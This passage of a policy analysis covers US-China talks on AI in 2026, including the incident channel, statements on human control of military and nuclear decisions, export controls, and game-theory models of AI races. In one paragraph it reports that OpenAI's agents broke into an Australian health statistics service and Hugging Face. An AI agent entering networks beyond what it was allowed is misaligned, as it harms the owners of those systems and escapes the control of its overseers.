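| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Duty to report one | None | None |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese text refers to AI throughout, as does Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026). Two months later, in the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence and only Trump uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" (杨 and 王, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*).

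This is probably just a matter of style, but it could cause trouble in a dispute. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. A government that did not want to report an embarrassing failure could argue that an ordinary model had caused it, so it was not an "SI incident".

The governments also disagree about where the talks might lead. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further talks with the United States and stressed the UN's central role in governing AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Kratsios also supported the dialogue, but wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

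### Who runs the channel, and what counts as an incident?

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in public statements about staffing, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert.

Bessent gave the most detailed account of the planned incident channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. Each country would use it to warn the other promptly when one of its own models is behind a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He expected the wider dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. He also hoped it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews'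 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him.

China's public summary does not include these topics. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run news site 中国经济网, suggests a fairly similar agenda that includes controllability, malicious use and sudden emergencies, but the commentary is not a government statement.

Cold War agreements were more explicit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and an annex specified the telegraph circuits and equipment. Each government was responsible for keeping its end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

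The AI channel has no rule like the 1971 one, and such a rule would be harder to write. A nuclear detonation is a fairly clear event, but AI incidents range from a chatbot's bad advice to an agent that breaks into a foreign government's network. The US proposed alerts about incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan, but neither government's published text includes that threshold.

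OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 and Hugging Face in July. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, China might want to know within hours that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But the American government could only send that message if the company had told it about the break-in, and the Australian case did not become public until September. A fast line between governments therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

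According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting incidents and a common understanding of how to respond.

Bessent's role also shows that responsibility for the talks has shifted within each government. National security officials and diplomats led the delegations in Geneva in 2024. In 2026 the US Treasury has taken the lead, and China's commerce ministry places the dialogue under the trade consultations. This helps in practice because the trade negotiators meet often and have a truce to maintain. However, trade officials do not usually investigate cyberattacks or command armed forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

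### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. The summit took place on 19 November, alongside a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Accounts of what the summit achieved on AI vary a good deal.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military AI. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

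BigGo Finance reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured having at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control and suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions.

The claim about military AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements.

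Bessent described this understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version covers every decision, down to which drone attacks which vehicle. The other two would let armies automate anything they did not consider major.

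"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets without reading it is still involved. But the understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons, which no earlier bilateral statement on human control did.

The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes a Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen, but the White House does not appear to have published any agreed text on military AI. China's account does not contradict Bessent's, because Xi's remark about human control could cover armies as well as companies. But China would probably have mentioned a new military commitment, as it did after Lima. More likely, the presidents found they agreed on a general idea, and Bessent described it as firmer than it was. China may also have accepted the idea but not wanted to announce it while countries were arguing over the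 same subject at the CCW.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and neither appears to have reported since that it happened. They might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, which would satisfy the wording of both texts. But a few minutes of talk between two leaders would not achieve what specialists could by comparing how they test models.

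### The five-part test

| | Lima statement | Incident channel | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Party** | Both presidents | Both governments | Both presidents, on the American account |
| **Act** | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Set up a channel | Involve a human in military decisions, perhaps only major ones |
| **Date or threshold** | No date; nuclear use is arguably a threshold | None | "Major", with no definition |
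| **Observation** | None | Each side can tell whether the line works | None |
| **Cost** | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The Lima statement is a borderline case because it has two of the five parts, or three if nuclear use counts as a threshold. It is weakest on observation, because neither country lets the other see how its leaders would receive and authorise a nuclear order.

The incident channel has three parts, so the promise to set it up counts as concrete, but it covers only installing the line. Neither government has promised to report incidents over it, which would be more valuable. Even if both did, each would still not see incidents that the other didn't report.

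The Shenzhen understanding has one part, or two if the act is read generously. Either way, it depends on an interview that one side's finance minister gave.

The least ambitious promise, to hold another exchange by November, does best, with four of the five parts. It specified the parties, the act and a date, and anyone could have checked whether the governments kept it if they had announced the meeting. Nobody outside the two governments can yet confirm that they kept the promise.

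### Does any of this matter?

Supporters of such measures often point to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A direct teletype link opened the following year. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

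AI could produce similar confusion. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, after an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air when a closer review showed that a chatbot had misidentified the material. CNN's sources said the episode had almost started a war. Feng's article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in American mistakes, but the original report was American.

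A second argument is that talking makes later agreements easier. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hold back even that. The US-Soviet hotline came before the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It probably didn't cause either of them, but it meant the two governments already had a direct line of communication when they negotiated them.

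There is also a Chinese-American precedent. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and that they would set up a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months, although the decline had begun a year before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. This short political promise may therefore have had some effect for a while, but unlike the promises on AI, it was backed by a threat of sanctions.

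Critics can point to the poor record of hotlines between Washington and Beijing. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. The two countries later set up a direct line between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

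In both cases China had a grievance and saw no advantage in reassuring the Americans. An AI accident could be different, since the government whose model had escaped would want the other side to believe it was an accident. But a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. To be convincing, the message would probably have to include technical details, such as which model was responsible and what it had done. The two governments would need to settle in advance what they were willing to disclose.

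The promises about human involvement have a different problem, which is that neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding requires anyone to check what an AI system reports. The incident with the Chinese ship would have satisfied every version of Bessent's formula, since a human analyst asked the chatbot for help and other people circulated the report and planned the operation. They were wrong because they believed the chatbot. Human control eventually worked because somebody checked the report again.

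One criticism is that none of these steps restrains anything. Neither country has agreed to delay a model, share a test result or give up a weapon. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

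That criticism is accurate, but it counts less against the incident channel than against the other two promises. A channel is supposed to reduce misunderstanding while the competition continues, so it can succeed without restraining either side. The Lima and Shenzhen statements are about how governments will behave, so they should change that behaviour or at least keep it from getting worse. So far there is no evidence that either has done so. The most that can be said for the Lima statement is that it is easy to keep, and that an officer in either country who opposed automating part of the nuclear command system could now quote the president.

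Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects tariffs and the trade truce to be on their agenda. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so anything new on AI would probably come from the two presidents directly. They could name the offices at each end of the channel, agree on what counts as an incident and send a test message without giving up any military or commercial advantage. If they haven't done that by the spring, it will be hard to believe they are ready for anything more demanding.

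## Which policies kept the two governments from bargaining?

In 2020 and 2021, the United States and China each aimed mainly to lead in AI. Neither government's strategy included an offer to limit its own AI if the other did the same, and American restrictions on Chinese technology companies made such an offer less likely. Officials also thought the most powerful kinds of AI were a long way off. They now take the dangers more seriously, but both countries have since adopted export controls on AI. The United States also kept its chip controls out of the September 2026 talks.

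### Two plans to lead the world

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The English text comes from Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*. The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It aims for China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates). The planners admitted that China still lacked high-end chips, a weakness that American officials later exploited.

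One of the plan's six main tasks is "military-civilian integration". Research institutes, universities, companies and military manufacturers would communicate routinely and share AI technology between civilian and military uses. The armed forces would use it for command decisions, simulated battles and equipment. A limit on China's civilian AI would therefore also have slowed its military AI, and American negotiators could not easily have treated a Chinese AI company as purely civilian.

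The planners did promise that China would take part in governing AI globally and would promote new international AI organisations, as it did in Shanghai nine years later. But that promise is one line in a passage mostly about helping Chinese companies expand abroad and attracting foreign research to China.

The Trump administration launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019 with an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order called continued leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the economy and national security. It directed agencies to make AI a research priority, reduce barriers to its use and protect it from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order did not name China, but most readers probably understood that it meant China. Its main international aims were to open foreign markets to American AI and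 preserve the American advantage.

Two years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". According to NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, asked for $40 billion in federal money for AI research, which they called "a modest down payment", and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025.

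Besides its proposal on nuclear weapons, the commission recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China on new technology, to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and to air concerns about particular uses of AI. But NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended cooperation only where it served the national interest and "from a position of strength", which meant investing at home and coordinating with allies. China expected to be stronger in 2030 than in 2021, so it also had a reason to wait. If each government wants to be ahead of the other before it negotiates, they will never both be ready at the same time.

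### Restrictions on companies, and little contact between armed forces

By 2021 the United States was restricting some of the companies that an AI agreement would have had to cover. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. That October the department added several AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, for their alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2020 it extended the Huawei rules to any factory in the world that used American technology to make Huawei's chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains.

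A January 2021 draft of the NSCAI report names six companies that China supported as "national champions" in AI. Three of them (Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime) were on the US Entity List. But American policy was looser in practice than these listings suggest. The United States was then still approving most licences to export controlled chip technology to China, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

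China also had export controls. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and speech recognition to the technologies that companies need permission to export. This gave it a say in the sale that the Trump administration was demanding of TikTok.

The two armed forces had little contact, which made agreement on rules for AI weapons unlikely. Defence officials held a first video meeting on crisis communications in October 2020, but the Chinese delegation missed annual talks on safety at sea that December. Mark Milley, the top American general, telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Biden's defence secretary did not speak to a Chinese counterpart until April 2022, partly because the two sides disagreed about which Chinese official was his equal.

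### What each side meant by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Creemers and colleagues translated it as "security" in the 2017 plan's section on supervising the *anquan* of AI. The section begins with national security and the protection of secrets. The planners were concerned about employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Elsewhere they recommended using AI to follow the psychology of groups and maintain social stability.

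Safety appears in the 2019 US executive order on AI mostly alongside privacy and confidentiality, as something agencies should preserve while removing barriers to AI. Security in the order meant defending US systems against attack and keeping US technology away from rivals.

Surveillance shows how far apart these ideas were. China's planners listed AI for video analysis, biometric identification and policing as a contribution to public *anquan*. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who valued individual liberty.

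Neither the plan nor the order dealt at length with loss of human control. The Chinese plan came closer by listing "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, an obscure phrase that seems to refer to machines departing from human purposes. If the two governments had signed a statement on "AI safety" in 2021, both could have been sincere and still had different dangers in mind.

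### How far away advanced AI seemed

In June 2020 the American company OpenAI began to give outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), cites the GPT-3 paper when describing systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and says few people would have predicted this five years earlier.

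Even so, the commissioners called AI's abilities "narrow and deep" and thought the best systems lacked common sense. In their January 2021 draft, they described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They were more worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap drones. Given that forecast, they had little reason to propose limits on general-purpose AI.

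A shorter forecast did not make American advisers more willing to bargain, however. In November 2024 the USCC, a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, urged Congress to fund AI companies in pursuit of "U.S. AGI leadership". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. It took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously and concluded that the United States should build it first.

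### Promising on behalf of private companies

Even a willing American president could not have promised China much about GPT-3's successors, because private companies were building them and no federal law required a company to tell the government about a training run. An executive agreement with China would not by itself have created that duty. DeepMind, a leading laboratory owned by Google, worked mainly from London, so the British government would have had to be involved too.

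Presidents have since found some ways to influence the laboratories. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports on the largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The rule lasted only 15 months, so China could hardly have relied on it.

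In June 2026 Trump signed an order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the United States the global leader in AI. The order called only for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The American government can evidently stop a release, though stopping a training run would probably require a new law.

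China's government had more power over its companies. The 2017 plan left many technical choices to them, but the NSCAI draft argued that Chinese law made it nearly impossible for a company to shield its data from the authorities. That power would help China keep a promise but also hide a breach, since a company under government orders would be unlikely to reveal one.

### Two accounts of distrust

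The American commissioners saw China's political system as the problem. They wrote that Chinese progress in AI would not concern them on security grounds if China were not "a single-party authoritarian regime" that threatened American interests. As evidence, they cited the surveillance of Uyghurs, a "systemic campaign" to obtain foreign technology illicitly, and the flow of commercial technology to the Chinese military.

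In the Chinese account, the United States is trying to stop a competitor's rise and calls this national security. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that the United States had long wanted tighter chip controls and was using the recent controversy around Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, as a pretext.

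Each side can find support for its suspicions in the other's documents. China's plan does direct civilian AI towards the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has used its controls to try to sustain its lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, which goes beyond keeping chips out of weapons. The NSCAI commissioners rejected a Chinese-style fusion of the military and civilian sectors, but also wanted the government to shape private technology "for national security ends".

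### What has changed since 2021

Some of the obstacles are smaller now. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks in November 2023, after China had suspended several of them over Taiwan. The two governments' ideas of safety also overlap more. Chinese standards officials revised a national framework on AI safety in September 2025, and the revised framework discusses loss of human control. Xi also raised the subject in Shenzhen.

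The overlap is only partial. Since 2023, Chinese rules for public chatbots have also required their output to uphold "core socialist values". In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The United States still aims to lead in AI. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says that AI leadership will promote American "dominance across many domains".

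### Export controls on both sides

In October 2022 the Biden administration went beyond restricting individual companies and began to control exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Companies and governments have been adjusting to each other's moves ever since:

| Date | US measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia made versions for China with connections between chips a third slower |
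| Oct 2023 | Controls based on a chip's total performance and its density | Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below the limits |
| Dec 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | The Trump administration rescinded it that May |
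| Spring 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | In August the administration approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| Dec 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, for a 25% share | The Commerce Department changed its rules to match in January 2026 |
| Nov 2026 | Controls on chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen |

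The newest rule concerns renting chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

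The Commerce Department announced the rule restricting China's access to AI chips on 16 November, as Trump headed to China (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026), and it took effect three days later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales and preparing for a Chinese response. The summit still went ahead, so the controls did not stop the two presidents from talking.

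The controls do give the United States something to bargain with. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the controls have kept China from getting the extreme ultraviolet machines that print modern AI chips, and that Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry does. Chinese chipmakers are partly making up for the lack of these machines by using older ones, which the 2022 rules did not fully cover.

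The United States has traded away some of these controls, but not in exchange for commitments on AI safety. In July 2025 it lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. When the two sides discussed AI in September 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc calls these controls the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention chips.

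Chips would be much harder to leave out of an agreement limiting advanced AI than out of talks on an incident channel. China would be accepting limits on its models while the United States also restricted its access to chips, so it would presumably want some of those restrictions eased in return. American officials could answer that more chips would help China build the systems the agreement was meant to limit.

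China has since proposed wider controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

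The draft could become another subject that negotiators have to avoid. But the ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. To apply the rules, its officials will have to decide which models are sensitive enough to restrict, and any agreement on advanced AI would require a similar decision.

### Pressure at home

At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave much the same reason in his 2019 order, but many of the people who build advanced AI now disagree with him in public.

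On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

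In November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laboratories would have to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape their own regulation to their advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because large laboratories can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new competitors can. It is less convincing when applied to the waiting period, which would mainly delay the leading companies. It also doesn't explain the July letter very well, although many of the employees who signed it presumably own shares in their companies.

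The harder objection to Amodei's plan concerns China. If Dan Wang is right that the American lead is six to nine months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a quarter to a half of it, and companies would have to wait again before each big step. The more seriously Congress took the plan, the more it would want a matching promise from China. Companies cannot negotiate that promise, which may be why the July letter called for an international effort and not just a domestic law.

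AI developers in China do not appear to have run a comparable campaign. So far Trump has been willing to talk to China about AI but unwilling to slow American companies. The two governments could still agree on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the United States cannot offer to slow its own AI development in exchange for China doing the same.

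## Why might rivals cut safety when both would gain from restraint?

The United States and China could both prefer that each take more care with advanced AI, yet each could still decide to take less. A country that slows down alone may lose ground, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this problem in two standard ways, as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It matters which one fits AI, because an agreement that would hold in a stag hunt can collapse in a prisoner's dilemma.

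### Two games, one number apart

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, uses a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the slower one's chance drops to x.

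Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is 1. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second:

| c = 1 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by accelerating, whether or not China does. It scores 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and score 5, although each would score 6 if both held back. Promises alone don't help, because even a country that completely trusts its rival gains by breaking its own word. An agreement needs an enforced penalty large enough to cancel that gain.

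Now raise the cost of the danger from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| c = 3 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. The United States now does best by doing whatever it expects China to do, whether that is holding back or accelerating. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration can both last, and assurance about the other side's conduct can be enough to reach restraint, the better outcome. With these payoffs, each country must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before holding back is its own best choice. If c were 10, being 20% sure would be enough.

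The model changes from one game to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, expresses the boundary as a probability. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. A country that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, compared with zero if nobody builds. Restraint is better once p exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1%. One reader objected that individual leaders might value victory much more highly, for example if superintelligence could save them from ageing.

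*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for disaster, so a country that holds back alone can only lose. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. Many officials may well think this way, but the paper assumes these priorities rather than deriving them mathematically.

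Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that advocates of a race should, on their own assumptions, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear superpower, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. Rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it finished, and whoever controlled the system could overwhelm domestic checks on power. They conclude that informed and rational states would race only if they expected others to, as in a stag hunt. The argument is weakest in assuming that states are informed, because a government that doubts the danger will not weigh it when deciding whether to race.

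Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If China put the cost at 3 and the United States put it at 1, China would want to hold back only if the United States did, but the United States would accelerate anyway, so China would too. A shared assessment of the danger, like the one governments requested at Bletchley, can therefore affect what they do even if it isn't binding.

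Restraint is somewhat easier to sustain when countries choose their pace repeatedly, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. But in the repeated game modeled by Abraham and colleagues, play ends when someone builds AGI. The threat works best when AGI seems unlikely in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI gets closer, when restraint would matter most.

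### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up, not just which of two speeds they would choose. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

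Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by d. The laggard compares two options:

1. It lets the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
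2. It cuts its own safety to just below s − d, which is enough to overtake the leader. It can then expect about s − d.

The second option is better when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore set safety no higher than d/e, capped at 1, because a higher level would give the laggard a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

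With d = 0.2, enmity makes a large difference:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Payoffs in the race (leader, laggard) | Payoffs if both choose total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0 |

At the two lower levels of enmity, both teams would gain from an agreement on total safety, even though the team that is behind would certainly lose the race. At full enmity, that team gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree.

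Nobody can measure enmity between governments on this scale, so the percentages are not forecasts. The ratio of the gap between the two countries (d) to their enmity (e) is more useful. American chip controls may widen the gap, which would make the leader safer, but they may also increase China's hostility. If a policy doubled both d and e, the leader's safety would not change.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities may lie anywhere in a range twice as wide as the range for safety. According to the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Teams that know no capabilities choose a level of safety that suits an average race. When both teams know both capabilities,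 the leader cuts safety sharply if the other team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest in every case they examined, but that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Their result concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, not of its precautions. Ideally, an inspector would report only the precautions, but the transparency-security trade-off makes it hard to do so without revealing capabilities too.

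### Three doubtful assumptions

In this model, the first AI determines the whole outcome. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, disputes this and criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to use AI in the economy and in national security. If coming second still brings much of the benefit, e is lower and the leader can be more careful. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe once e is 0.2 or less.

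Katzke and Futerman think the winner of an AI race could gain a decisive military advantage only if AI capabilities jumped suddenly and could also overcome nuclear deterrence. Nobody can rule this out, so a government may race because it fears the possibility.

In the model, teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that real developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, even when they try to act responsibly. The most optimistic developer will probably take the fewest precautions and so has a better chance of winning. Its optimism may be mistaken, in which case the winner's AI would be more dangerous than most developers had expected.

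The third assumption is that each competitor acts as a single team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models two identical players, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. American companies race each other as well as China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that the US government is reluctant to regulate the race between companies largely because of the race with China. If he is right, controlling American companies would require an agreement with China, but the government would still have to make the companies comply.

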